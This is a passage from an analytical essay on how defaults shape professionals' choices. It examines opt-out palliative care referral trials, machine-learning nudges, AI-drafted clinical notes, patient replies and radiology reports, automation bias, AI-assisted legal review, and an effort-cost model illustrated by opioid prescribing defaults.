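To refer a patient in the usual way, an oncologist has to recognize that the patient is suitable, explain palliative care and place the referral. BE-a-PAL relieved oncologists of all three tasks. The opt-out clinics had the algorithm's selection, the default, the request for a reason and the nurse's scripted call, and the control clinics had none of them. The difference of 35.6 percentage points therefore measures the whole package, and the trial cannot show how much of it came from the default. (Clinicians in both groups received reports comparing their referral rates with their colleagues',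 so those reports do not explain the difference.)

Parikh gives the nurse coordinator part of the credit. The ASCO Post quotes him as saying that the coordinator presented palliative care as extra support during cancer treatment, whereas many oncologists present it as end-of-life care. Most patients also saw a specialist within two weeks, many of them by video or phone, which must have made palliative care easier to accept.

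A third group of clinics could have isolated the effect of the default. Their oncologists would have received the same message, but the same nurse would have called only after the oncologist replied to approve the referral. If 40 percent of patients in those clinics had completed a visit, the improvement would be due mostly to the nurse and the message, whereas if 15 percent had, it would be due mostly to the default.

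### The same idea in 11 hospitals

*Default palliative care consultation for seriously ill hospitalized patients* (Courtright, Madden and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger trial, with 34,239 patients at 11 US hospitals. The patients were 65 or older and had advanced lung disease, dementia or kidney failure. Every hospital started with usual care and switched to default orders at a randomly chosen time. Scott Halpern, who had argued for medical defaults in 2007, was the senior author.

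Courtright and Halpern described the process on the GeriPal podcast. The EHR picked out patients by fixed criteria, such as two hospital stays in the past year for someone with lung disease. At 2 p.m. on the patient's second day in hospital, it created an order for a palliative care consultation. When the attending doctor opened the chart, an alert explained why the patient qualified and how to cancel the order. The order became active 24 hours later unless someone had canceled it. Halpern said canceling it was no harder than ordering a consultation normally is.

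The main results cover the 24,065 patients who stayed at least 72 hours. The share who had a consultation rose from 16.6 percent under usual care to 43.9 percent with the default, and the consultations took place 1.2 days earlier on average. Clinicians canceled fewer than 10 percent of the orders. In just over half of those cases, they said the patient did not need palliative care at the time, according to Healio's *Default palliative care orders help more patients with COPD receive consultation* (2024).

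BE-a-PAL also ended at 43.9 percent, but the match is a coincidence. The Tennessee figure is the share of cancer outpatients who completed a visit within 12 weeks, and most of the others had declined when the nurse called. The hospital figure is the share of inpatients with other diseases whom a palliative care team saw during their stay. Nearly half of the patients with a default order had no consultation even though nobody had canceled the order. Some died or went home first. The researchers had not required hospitals to add palliative care staff, so the teams also chose whom to see, as they always had on busy days. The default had moved much of the choice from the patient's doctor to the team. Halpern said he had never expected or wanted the teams to see everyone.

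The National Institute on Aging's *Can palliative care consults in hospitals improve end of life care* (2024) takes the low cancellation rate as a sign that clinicians are likely to find the process acceptable. The hospital figure is somewhat better evidence of this than the Tennessee one, because an alert that appears when a doctor opens the chart is harder to miss than a message in an inbox. Clinicians in the two trials objected about equally often, which suggests that unread messages don't fully explain why so few objected in Tennessee, though the doctors and patients were too different for the comparison to prove it.

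Default orders did not reduce the length of hospital stays, the trial's primary outcome. They did lead to more do-not-resuscitate orders and more discharges to hospice, while deaths in hospital stayed about the same. Halpern thinks these results suggest that patients received care closer to their wishes, but accepts that they don't prove it.

The researchers also used the default as an instrumental variable, the method that Chapman and colleagues propose for comparing treatments. They estimated that 27.3 percent of patients (43.9 minus 16.6) had a consultation only because of the default. Raeke (2024) reports in *A scalable strategy to increase inpatient palliative care* that the median stay for these patients was 9.6 percent shorter. The estimate could be wrong if the alert itself changed doctors' plans, since it told them that a patient might need palliative care.

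### Algorithms that only remind

Another group of trials used machine-learned predictions but left the action to the oncologist. In *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians*, Manz, Parikh and colleagues (2020) wanted oncologists to hold more serious illness conversations, in which they ask patients what they understand about their prognosis and what matters most to them. A model estimated each patient's risk of dying within 180 days. Each week, clinicians at nine University of Pennsylvania cancer clinics received an email comparing their number of conversations with their colleagues', and a list of up to six high-risk patients with appointments the following week. On the morning of each appointment, they received a text message suggesting the conversation.

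This trial also had an opt-out default, because clinicians got the text unless they ticked a box to stop it for a particular patient. But the text was only a reminder, so if an oncologist did nothing, the conversation with the patient did not happen.

Serious illness conversations took place at 3.6 percent of high-risk patients' visits before the change and 15.2 percent after it. Manz, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations*, followed the same trial for 40 weeks and found a lasting increase, from 3.4 to 13.5 percent. Most visits by high-risk patients still had no recorded conversation, even though the predictions were informative. By the end of follow-up, 35.2 percent of the high-risk patients had died, compared with 3.4 percent of the others.

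The researchers suggested in 2020 that sending the reminders by default may have been the most powerful part of the intervention, but acknowledged that they could not separate the effects of its parts. There is some reason to doubt this suggestion, because conversations also rose from 0.9 to 3.0 percent of visits by patients whom the model had not flagged, and clinicians received no texts about those patients. The weekly comparisons with colleagues may have caused this increase, or clinicians may have begun to think more about prognosis in general.

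Parikh, who worked on the trial, said in Relias Media's *Tool Identifies Patients in Need of Serious Illness Conversations* that a small number of physicians who believed in the program produced most of the increase. Others doubted that the flagged patients were at high risk. A skeptical oncologist could simply ignore a reminder, but in BE-a-PAL the referral went ahead unless she replied within 48 hours.

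Takvorian, Gabriel and colleagues (2024), in *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer*, tested whether two additions would make the text reminders more effective. The clinicians of all 4,450 patients received the texts. Some clinicians also received weekly comparisons with their colleagues, and some patients received a short questionnaire to prepare them for the conversation. Clinicians recorded conversations with 11.2 percent of patients with the texts alone and 11.5 percent when either addition was used alone. With both additions, they did so with 14.1 percent, a gain that barely reached statistical significance.

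### How far the trials can be compared

| Trial | If the clinician does nothing | What the researchers counted | Comparison group | Full intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parikh and colleagues | A nurse offers the patient a visit | Patients who completed a palliative care visit | 8.3% | 43.9% |
| Courtright and colleagues | The consultation order becomes active | Patients who had a consultation | 16.6% | 43.9% |
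| Manz and colleagues | No conversation | High-risk patients' visits with a recorded conversation | 3.6% | 15.2% |
| Takvorian and colleagues | No conversation | Patients with a recorded conversation | 11.2% (texts alone) | 14.1% |

The two trials in which action went ahead unless someone objected had the largest increases in percentage points. The order changes when the increases are measured as ratios. Conversations in the first Manz trial roughly quadrupled, while consultations in the hospital trial rose by a factor of 2.6.

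The trials also measured different kinds of outcomes. An EHR can place a referral while the oncologist sees another patient, and someone else then does the work. But a default can't make a conversation about dying happen, because that takes the oncologist's own time and some courage. Some of the gap between the trials would therefore probably remain even if they had all used the same kind of prompt.

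Takvorian and colleagues counted palliative care referrals as a secondary outcome, which makes their trial more comparable to BE-a-PAL. About 8 percent of patients in every group received a referral within six months. That is similar to the rate of completed visits in BE-a-PAL's control clinics, but the texts in Takvorian's trial prompted a conversation rather than a referral, and its patients had a wider range of cancers than those in BE-a-PAL.

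Trials of prompts that did recommend palliative care are a fairer comparison for default orders. *Effect of an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support Tool on Palliative Care Referral* (2023) describes a trial at two hospitals in which a machine-learned tool triggered a recommendation for a consultation. The consultation rate was 1.44 times that of usual care, well below the 2.6-fold increase with default orders.

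*Impact of a machine learning algorithm on time to palliative care* sets out the plan for a primary care trial at the Mayo Clinic that resembled BE-a-PAL without the default. Each week, palliative care specialists reviewed the 40 patients with the highest predicted need. If they agreed that a patient in the intervention group needed a consultation, they messaged the patient's doctor to recommend one. They sent messages about 142 patients. The doctors ordered consultations for 72, and 37 completed one during the trial. So about half of the referrals went ahead when the doctor had to act, compared with nine in ten in BE-a-PAL, where the doctor had to act to stop them. Disagreement seems to explain few of the referrals that did not go ahead. In a survey that 28 of the 92 doctors answered, only two gave it as a reason for not ordering a consultation, while ten said that the patient was not interested.

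Doctors may not need much persuading that palliative care is appropriate. In *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy*, physicians read descriptions of hypothetical patients and recommended palliative care for 69.9 percent of them. Seeing a machine-learned estimate of the patient's risk of death changed only 0.7 percent of these recommendations. Recommending a referral in a questionnaire takes little effort, and hypothetical patients cannot refuse, so real referral rates are bound to be lower. Still, if most doctors already favor these referrals, BE-a-PAL probably worked more by placing referrals that many oncologists would have endorsed anyway than by telling them something new.

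### Predictions joined to opt-out orders

BE-a-PAL and the hospital trial both selected patients by fixed rules, and the trials with machine-learned models left the final step to the clinician. A trial that began in February 2026 combines a mortality prediction with an opt-out order for patients whose predicted risk of dying within a year is at least 70 percent. Its registration, republished by Syfrah (2025), lists Halpern and Courtright as lead investigators and a target of 78,302 patients at 48 hospitals.

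In one group of hospitals, the EHR orders a specialist palliative care consultation for all of these patients, and clinicians have 24 hours to cancel it. In another, an alert prompts specially trained staff to record what palliative care they have provided themselves or explain why they have provided none. The third group gives usual care. Patients with a predicted risk of 95 percent or more get the default order in every group, so the trial can test the default only among patients with a risk of 70 to 94 percent. The researchers expect to finish collecting data on the main outcome, days alive and out of hospital, in late 2029.

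Comparing these groups can't separate the effect of the default from that of the information, because none of them includes clinicians who see the prediction but have to order the consultation themselves. *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)* describes a trial in 181 primary care practices that has a prediction-only group. Clinicians in that group see a flag on patients at elevated risk of an overdose. Others also get alerts that require an active choice and a reason for declining. The comparison will show how much the alerts add to the prediction, but neither group has an order that goes ahead if the clinician does nothing.

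## Labels, drafts and replies filled in by AI

A clinician reviewing an opt-out referral only has to decide whether the patient should have the consultation. But an AI-drafted clinic note can contain dozens of statements about symptoms, doses and plans, and each one stays in the record unless the clinician changes it.

Suppose a patient with chest pain mentions at the end of a visit that she has stopped taking her blood thinner. The AI-drafted note leaves out the blood thinner and gives the wrong dose for another drug. Her doctor can catch the wrong dose by comparing that line with what he knows, but he has to remember the blood thinner without a reminder on the page. He also has to decide when he has checked the note enough, which is hardly an issue with a ticked box.

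Accepting something false, like the dose, is an error of commission, while failing to add something the software missed, like the blood thinner, is an error of omission. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) note in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* that when software raises no alert, the user has no obvious cue to look again. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts notes from recorded conversations, also describes omissions as hard to spot because the reader must notice what is missing.

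The draft is a default for both errors, since the wrong dose and the omission both remain if the doctor does nothing. An adherence rate measures only part of this effect, because it shows how many of the draft's statements the doctor kept but not what he would have written without a draft.

### Labeling medical notes with and without suggestions

*Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (Levy, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) reports an early controlled comparison that measured both errors. Participants labeled the medical terms in hospital notes, which makes the notes usable for large studies of patient records. For each term, they highlighted the words and then picked the matching concept from a vocabulary of more than 400,000. The work takes medical knowledge because the notes are full of shorthand. For example, "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis, mitral stenosis,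 mental status or medical student.

The 18 participants are called clinicians in the paper, though 14 of them were still in medical school. Each participant spent about eight hours on the task, in two stages.

In the first stage, the clinicians highlighted every term themselves. Six of them then saw a list of ten suggested labels, seven saw a deliberately worse list, and five had only a search bar. The better list included a correct label 83 percent of the time and the worse one 73 percent. Clinicians with either list took a median of 3 seconds to label a term, compared with 6 seconds for those with only the search bar.

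The clinicians usually noticed when the list lacked a correct label. Those with the better list searched further for only 17 percent of terms when it contained a correct label, but for 85 percent when the software had found none. They did worse when the researchers had removed a correct label that the software would normally have offered. Clinicians with the worse list searched further for only 73 percent of those terms and labeled about 53 percent correctly, compared with 76 percent in the other two groups. Some chose a label that was close but wrong, such as "ultrasonography" for an echocardiogram. The list preselected nothing, so these mistakes came from expecting it to be right rather than from a default.

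For the second stage, Levy and colleagues randomly reassigned the clinicians and gave everyone the better list. Most of them also received notes in which the software had already highlighted 76 percent of the terms and filled in a label for each. They could accept a label with one click, change it or delete it. Three clinicians received notes with nothing filled in. The table shows medians for each group, except in the last row, which shows averages.

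| | Labels filled in | Nothing filled in |
|---|---|---|
| Terms found, where the software's label was correct | Over 99% | 89% |
| Terms found, where the software had marked nothing | 58% | 74% |
| Compound terms found, where the software had marked nothing | 31% | 64% |
| Change since the first stage in finding such unmarked terms | Down 12% | Up 4% |

The clinicians corrected most of the software's wrong labels. The median clinician accepted 17 percent of them unchanged, though one accepted 8 percent and another 58 percent. Ten clinicians accepted the label "persistence", defined as mental perseverance, for a patient's persistent cough. One group also received labels on words that should have had none, and kept a third of those labels. Flagging some labels as low-confidence made no noticeable difference.

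The errors of omission were less visible to the clinicians. In exit surveys, every clinician who had worked with filled-in labels said they made it easier to label the remaining terms. One wrote of double-checking for parts that had no label, yet the share of such terms that this clinician labeled had fallen from 63 to 37 percent between the stages. In *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), online shoppers also often underestimated how much AI summaries had influenced them. Clinicians who had done well in the first stage were no less affected by the filled-in labels than the others.

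Filled-in labels still raised the total number of terms found. Of every 100 terms, the software marked 76. Based on the medians in the table, clinicians without filled-in labels would miss about 8 of those 76 and 6 of the other 24, while clinicians with them would miss almost none of the 76 but 10 of the other 24. Clinicians with filled-in labels would miss fewer terms overall, but nearly all of their misses would be terms the software had also missed. If a hospital used those clinicians' labels to train the next version of the software, that version would learn that the missed terms need no label.

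The clinicians may have added less because they relied on the labels already filled in. Videos of some of the fastest clinicians showed them accepting those labels first and scanning the rest of the text afterward. Another clinician thought the marked sections were "fairly comprehensive". This is a form of implied endorsement, in which unmarked text looks unimportant because the software seems to have marked everything important.

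The comparison group had only three people, so the change within each person is better evidence. Only one clinician found a larger share of the unmarked terms once labels were filled in. However, nothing was at stake for patients, and people may check more carefully when their work affects patients.

The experiment nearly isolates the effect of pre-population, since both groups could consult the same list of labels. But only the clinicians who received filled-in labels could see where the software had found a term. In a complete test, the comparison group would have seen the same terms and labels in a side panel and entered each label themselves.

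### Draft replies to patients

Generative AI writes whole passages, so the professional has more to check. In 2025 Biro and colleagues tested this checking in a simulation. Twenty primary care physicians in the Baltimore and Washington area reviewed and edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages (Medical Economics, *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*). Four of the drafts contained serious errors.

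At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and only one physician caught all four. Between 35 and 45 percent sent each faulty draft unedited, so at least four physicians per draft edited it but left the error in. A hospital that counted edited drafts as checked would overestimate how well its doctors were reviewing them.

Two of the errors were visible in the text, a misspelled drug name and outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. The other two were omissions, in which the draft did not identify an emergency. One patient had signs of a blood clot. The other was a child with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, but the draft gave general advice about stomach viruses. Only five physicians caught that error, and they had to work out the diagnosis from the message because nothing in the draft pointed to it. But physicians also missed the visible errors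 at least 65 percent of the time, so the simulation is weak evidence that omissions are harder to catch.

In the survey afterward, 90 percent of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75 percent thought the drafts were safe to use. The researchers suggest that the physicians may have become less vigilant because most of the drafts were fine. If so, a better model would make fewer errors, but physicians might catch a smaller share of those that remained.

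All 20 physicians worked from drafts, so the simulation can't show how many would have missed the child's ketoacidosis when writing their own reply. It also can't separate the effect of having the reply box already filled in from the effect of reading the draft, because no physician saw the same draft beside an empty reply box.

In everyday practice, clinicians seem much less inclined to use these drafts. *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* followed 100 Dutch clinicians who sent 919 messages over 16 weeks. They started from the draft for 58 percent of the messages and from a blank reply for the rest. When they started from the draft, they kept more than a tenth of its text in only 43 percent of cases. So about three quarters of all the messages contained little or none of the AI's wording.

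At a large health system in New York, 75 professionals used 19.4 percent of the AI-drafted replies to patients, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). Use rose from 12 to 20 percent as the health system improved the instructions it gave the model. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also reports low adoption in live pilots, where clinicians nearly always edited the drafts they used.

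Part of the gap between the simulation and the clinics probably comes from how each presented the draft. Biro's physicians had to review and edit drafts. The Dutch clinicians chose between the draft and a blank reply, which is closer to an active choice, and could discard a poor draft before spending time on it. They presumably kept the plausible drafts, but these could still include the kind that Biro's physicians often sent, which were plausible but had one serious error.

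A draft saves effort only if it needs few changes. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations between patients and their primary care physicians. The researchers concluded that physicians may spend longer editing AI replies than writing their own. If people keep defaults to save work, as is usually argued, doctors would be expected to abandon drafts that take longer to edit than a new reply takes to write.

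### Notes and the orders inside them

Doctors have more reason to keep a drafted note, because they have to write one for every patient. Song, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, had six emergency physicians in Seoul write discharge notes for the same 50 past cases twice, first by hand and then, an hour later, by editing AI drafts that the researchers had loaded into the record. The median time per note fell from 69.5 to 32 seconds, though the physicians may have been faster partly because they already knew the cases.

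Three other emergency doctors rated the notes without knowing how each had been written. On a five-point scale, the handwritten notes scored 4.03 for completeness, the untouched drafts 4.34 and the edited drafts 4.23. Correctness scores followed the same order. The physicians' edits made the drafts more concise but, if anything, slightly less complete and less correct. When Song and colleagues counted only the first rating of each case, those small losses were no longer statistically significant. A doctor who left these drafts alone would usually have done well, so the high rate of agreement doesn't by itself show over-adherence.

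The edited notes were closer in wording to the AI drafts (an overlap of 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1) than to the notes the same physicians had written an hour earlier (0.69). For one of the six physicians, the edited notes resembled the physician's own earlier notes at least as much as the AI drafts.

Song and colleagues also checked the drafts for errors. One draft described a splint and a dressing that the patient had never received. Five of the six physicians deleted this, and the least experienced one left it in. Six other drafts omitted something. The physicians had left out the same items in 21 of 36 handwritten notes, which suggests that many of the items were minor. In the other 15 notes, the physician had thought the item worth recording. It would be most useful to know whether those physicians restored it when editing the draft, but Song and colleagues compared the omissions only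 with the handwritten notes. The audit therefore measures how well physicians removed invented material but not how well they filled gaps.

The Seoul study compares a draft with an empty note, so it cannot separate the effect of pre-filling from the effect of the information in the draft. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025) instead gave everyone a draft and varied who had written it. Ten resident doctors at NYU Langone Health edited two summaries of each of 100 hospital stays, one written by AI and one by the patient's own physicians. The residents did not know which was which and had three minutes to edit each summary.

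The residents changed 31.5 percent of the AI text and 44.8 percent of the physicians' text. Senior doctors then compared the edited versions and judged the AI-based ones more complete. But they found less invented or erroneous content in the physician-based version in 52 of 200 comparisons and in the AI-based version in 19, with no difference in the other 129. Most of the differences were slight.

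Neither pre-filling nor trust in AI can explain the difference, because both versions were already on the page and the residents did not know who had written them. More errors remained in the AI-based text after three minutes of editing. The AI drafts came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are now old models, and a newer one would probably leave fewer errors to find. The residents also added less to the AI drafts, about 197 characters on average compared with 359. This may not mean a loss of initiative like the one in Levy's experiment, because the AI drafts had fewer gaps to fill.

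Many clinics now use ambient AI, which listens to the visit and drafts the note. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a two-month pilot in 2024 in which 31 physicians used such a tool for 7,545 notes and checked 356 of them for errors. They found omissions in 18 percent of the checked notes and invented statements in 11.5 percent, according to *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, a review of AI in hospital paperwork. In 5.3 percent, an error could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected. Physicians changed a median of 9 percent of the text.

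The physicians in the pilot were judging drafts of their own visits, so the 18 percent leaves out any omissions they didn't notice. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, 10 physicians commented on AI summaries of patients' charts, and they also complained more about missing information than about invented information. Omissions are harder to notice than inventions, so they probably outnumber inventions by more than these figures suggest.

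Reviewing drafts removes many errors. *For the record* cites a reduction in clinically significant errors from 63.6 to 7.8 percent when people checked notes produced by speech recognition. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* analyzed 200 visits and found that clinicians concentrated on the content that matters most. Edits most often concerned orders such as laboratory tests and procedures (40 percent), followed by symptoms (30.3 percent) and prescriptions (27.3 percent). Only 7.2 percent concerned style.

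Those orders were text in a note. If the software also queues them for the doctor's signature, they become pre-ticked orders. An ordinary order set is ticked before the doctor has thought about the patient, whereas an ambient tool queues what the doctor has just said aloud. A correctly queued order therefore carries out a decision the doctor has already made, and a high acceptance rate would mostly show that the software had transcribed accurately. The doctor could still make either of the two errors, by signing for a blood test she had mentioned only as a possibility or by assuming that the software had queued a scan when it had not.

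### Radiology reports and missed findings

Radiologists have long started reports from templates, so an AI draft often replaces other pre-filled text. *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024) describes a pilot in which three radiologists edited either a standard template or a simulated AI draft. The researchers planted one to three errors in half of the cases. Average reporting time fell from 573 seconds with the template to 435 with the draft, and the number of clinically significant errors did not differ significantly. With only three radiologists, the pilot could easily have missed a real difference in errors. Both conditions started from pre-filled text, so the pilot also cannot show how pre-filling itself affects reports.

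Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, studied AI drafts in live care at a 12-hospital system. They compared 11,980 X-ray reports that radiologists wrote with AI drafts to 11,980 earlier reports by the same radiologists. Reports took 159.8 seconds on average with the drafts and 189.2 without them. Other radiologists reviewed 800 of the reports and found no difference in accuracy or omissions. Radiologists later amended 17 of the AI-assisted reports and 16 of the earlier ones.

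These results are more reassuring than Levy's. Radiologists still look at the image itself, and they edited the drafts heavily. The median number of changes equaled 31 percent of the draft's word count for chest X-rays and 63 percent for others. But radiologists chose when to use the drafts, and Huang and colleagues did not randomize their use, so the results may reflect radiologists and cases that were well suited to the drafts.

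Less experienced radiologists may gain more from AI drafts. In *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice*, junior radiologists who edited AI drafts scored 4.36 for report quality, against 4.12 for colleagues who wrote their own. As in most of these studies, only one group had the AI's information, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the default from the effect of that information.

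*Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) describes a test in which one radiologist checked 100 AI reports against their X-rays and found significant errors in eight. Two weeks later, the radiologist checked the same reports again with the model's step-by-step evidence for each one. On the second check, the radiologist found the same eight faulty reports and three more, though nothing at the end of the first check had indicated that any remained. The median time per report rose from 24.5 to 42.5 seconds. The evidence may have helped, or the radiologist may have benefited from the extra time and a second look.

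A study of mammograms suggests that errors of omission can occur even when the AI doesn't write a draft. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes the study, in which Taib and colleagues had radiologists read 60 mammograms with or without AI that marked suspicious areas. The AI missed the cancer in 14 cases. Radiologists detected 71 percent of those cancers on their own and 39 percent with the AI. They also searched the images less when the AI had failed to mark the right area.

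Radiologists also searched slightly less when the AI had marked something harmless, but these false alarms did not make them less accurate. Those using the AI correctly cleared 39 percent of such cases, compared with 21 percent for those reading alone. They could inspect a marked area and dismiss it, but they had no mark to direct them to a cancer the AI had missed.

The AI in that study did not fill in text or preselect an answer. Some of the omissions in Levy's experiment may therefore have occurred because participants trusted the software to direct their attention, and might have occurred even if the suggestions had appeared in a side panel instead of being filled in by default.

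### Law students reviewing default judgments

In law, a default judgment is a ruling for the plaintiff when the defendant does not respond. The term is unrelated to defaults in the sense of preset options. Only 6 percent of defendants respond to debt collection cases in the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, where staff attorneys have about four minutes to check each request for judgment. For *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues audited 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment. Of these, 4 percent had defects that should have prevented the judgment, and 10 percent had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount.

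The researchers built an assistant that checks a case against seven legal requirements, such as proof of the date of the last payment. For each part of a requirement, it displays "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied", with an explanation and quotations from the case files. They randomly assigned 66 law students to review cases with or without it, allowing ten minutes per case.

Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate in judging the requirements and spent 12.8 seconds (about 26 percent) less on each. When judging the last payment date, they were 88 percent accurate, compared with 78 percent for students without the assistant and 87 percent for the assistant alone. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some wrong recommendations where students without it had reached the right answer. This over-reliance affected only a few cases per requirement, and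 the gains from following correct recommendations outweighed it.

The task offered fewer opportunities for errors of omission than labeling notes or answering patients, because every student worked through the same checklist and didn't have to come up with the questions. A student could still overlook a defect in the files, but the on-screen checklist always included the requirement that the defect violated.

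The study did contain a true default, set by the system rather than the AI, which marked any unanswered requirement as satisfied if a student ran out of time. That rule favored the debt collector and applied equally with and without the assistant. The two groups differed in whether they saw the AI's recommendations, so the study measures the value of the assistant as a whole. To isolate the effect of a default, Worledge and colleagues would have needed a third group that saw the same recommendations with the AI's answer already selected.

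Counting the mistakes that reviewers catch also requires a reliable answer key. Worledge and colleagues used the majority answer of three trained law students, after pairs of them had agreed on 88 to 100 percent of the answers, depending on the requirement. The key can affect how much AI appears to help. Baltay and colleagues had 51 high-school students look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without AI. Measured against the labels in a public dataset, the AI raised their accuracy from 60.4 to 65.3 percent. A panel of radiologists then judged 23 of the images too ambiguous to call. On the other 27, the gain was smaller, from 78.4 to 80.8 percent, and no longer statistically significant. If the key contains the same mistake as the AI, reviewers who correct it are marked wrong.

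## How effort keeps the default in place

A doctor has to find a mistake in an AI-drafted note before correcting it, and finding it may take longer than fixing it. Besides clicking and typing, a professional who changes a default has to notice it, work out a better option and, in some systems, explain the change.

The main effort needed to change a default varies from screen to screen. A surgeon can change a preset of 12 doses to 20 in a second or two, but only if she notices the number, and none of the 16 surgeons interviewed about their new opioid default knew that it had changed. A ticked antibiotic is easy to see, but a doctor may need several minutes to find a suitable alternative for a patient with kidney disease. In BE-a-PAL, the trial of opt-out palliative care referrals, giving a reason was probably the main effort in stopping a referral.

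### When a change is worth making

Under a simple rule, a professional overrides a default only when the expected gain outweighs the effort of changing it. Comparing the two requires a common unit, such as the seconds of her own time a doctor would give up for a better prescription.

Suppose a doctor treats 100 patients for pain, and each prescription defaults to 12 tablets. If changing the number took no effort, she would keep 12 for 40 patients and change it for the other 60. For 15 of those 60, she has only a slight preference and would spend up to 5 seconds changing the number. For another 10, she would spend up to 30 seconds. The last 35 clearly need a different quantity, and she would spend ten minutes on each if she had to.

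| Cost of changing the number | Patients who get 12 tablets | Patients who get another number |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 60 |
| 10 seconds | 55 | 45 |
| 1 minute | 65 | 35 |
| 5 minutes | 65 | 35 |

If overriding the default takes a prescriber ten seconds, 15 more of her 100 patients get the default, but raising the time from one minute to five makes no difference. The size of the effect depends heavily on how many cases are close. If she had only a slight preference in 80 of the 100 cases, the same ten seconds could change most of her prescriptions.

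The example may also understate the harm defaults do. In each of the 15 closest cases, the doctor gives up an improvement that she values at 5 seconds of her time. But making a change takes the doctor's time and mostly benefits the patient, so on a busy afternoon she may demand a larger benefit than the patient would want her to.

Effort can keep a wrong default in place because a clinician has to check the default before she can know it is wrong. Suppose a preset dose is wrong for 1 patient in 200, and she would be willing to spend 20 minutes (1,200 seconds) to correct such an error. Checking takes 10 seconds per patient, but the average gain from a check is only 6 seconds (1,200 divided by 200), so she doesn't check, and that one patient gets the wrong dose. If the preset were wrong for 1 patient in 50, the average gain would be 24 seconds and she would check.

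Effort can therefore keep a default in place even in a clear case, if the professional hasn't yet recognized it as clear. By the same reasoning, people will probably check a more accurate tool less often. Biro's team suspected this of the physicians who reviewed draft replies.

Nobody makes these calculations at the screen, and the rule is only a rough guide to behavior. It mainly predicts that a small amount of effort will matter most where preferences are weak. But Samuelson and Zeckhauser's students showed the same pattern in a questionnaire, where switching took almost no work. People with weak preferences evidently stick with the status quo for other reasons too, so the pattern alone doesn't prove that effort is responsible.

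### Fifteen extra keystrokes

Ancker and colleagues counted the keystrokes and clicks needed to prescribe under one opioid default. In 2018 two New York organizations changed their prescribing screens so that a new prescription for a short-acting opioid opened at 12 tablets, enough for three days. A prescription that followed the three-day guideline took 9 keystrokes and clicks, and a longer one took 24. Clinicians could type over the default without giving a reason. Two informatics specialists counted the steps the software required by walking through the screens; they did not log what clinicians typed.

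At Weill Cornell Medicine, a multispecialty academic practice, the share of prescriptions for 12 tablets or fewer rose from about 12 percent to 31 percent. Short prescriptions had already been becoming more common since the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published its opioid guideline in 2016. After allowing for that trend, Ancker and colleagues estimated that the share jumped by 11 percentage points when the default changed. The jump was nearly the same for surgeons and other doctors.

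About 69 percent of prescriptions at the practice were still for more than three days, so clinicians usually did the extra typing. Fifteen keystrokes take a few seconds, and most of these clinicians presumably thought that treating their patients' pain, or keeping to their usual way of prescribing, justified the effort.

The second organization, the Institute for Family Health, runs primary care clinics for patients with low incomes or little insurance. About 44 percent of its opioid prescriptions were already short when the default changed. The estimated increase was 7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Ancker and colleagues suggest a ceiling effect. Under the rule, this would mean that clinicians who would readily accept a three-day supply were already prescribing it, so few close cases remained.

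That explanation is plausible, but the numbers only weakly support it. The change at the clinics could have been anything from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 17, a range that includes the 11-point rise at Weill Cornell. The clinics also wrote only about a fifth as many of these prescriptions, which made a real effect harder to detect. The default may have worked about equally well in both places.

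The clinics' order fields had been blank, so every opioid prescription took 24 keystrokes. With the new default, a long prescription still took 24, but a short one took fewer. Clinicians wrote 148 short prescriptions in the six months before the change and 147 in the six months after it, but the keystrokes needed to write them fell by almost two thirds, from 3,552 to 1,323.

Ancker and colleagues can't say how much of the jump at Weill Cornell came from the keystrokes saved by accepting the default. An email had told all staff that the new default followed the CDC guideline, and clinicians may have taken the preset 12 as advice. Isolating the effect of effort would have required a second screen that recommended 12 tablets just as prominently but let clinicians order 12 or 28 with the same number of clicks.

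### Finding the right answer takes work too

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, came closer to that comparison by varying the effort while keeping the advice the same. They gave 2,784 US residents who do small paid tasks online ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table had a single figure above it, such as a company's direct emissions in 2020, labelled as coming from an AI. The workers had to judge whether the figure was correct. The researchers had actually chosen the figures, so they controlled which were wrong.

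Half of the workers, chosen at random, only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to enter the right one. The researchers scored the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

Workers who had to enter the right figure rejected significantly fewer of the AI's figures. They let more wrong figures through but also rejected fewer right ones by mistake. These effects roughly canceled out, with accuracy at 68 percent with the requirement and 66 percent without it. The analysis showed no clear difference in accuracy after accounting for the workers' age, sex, attitudes and time on the task. Beck and colleagues describe the tendency to avoid work as weak.

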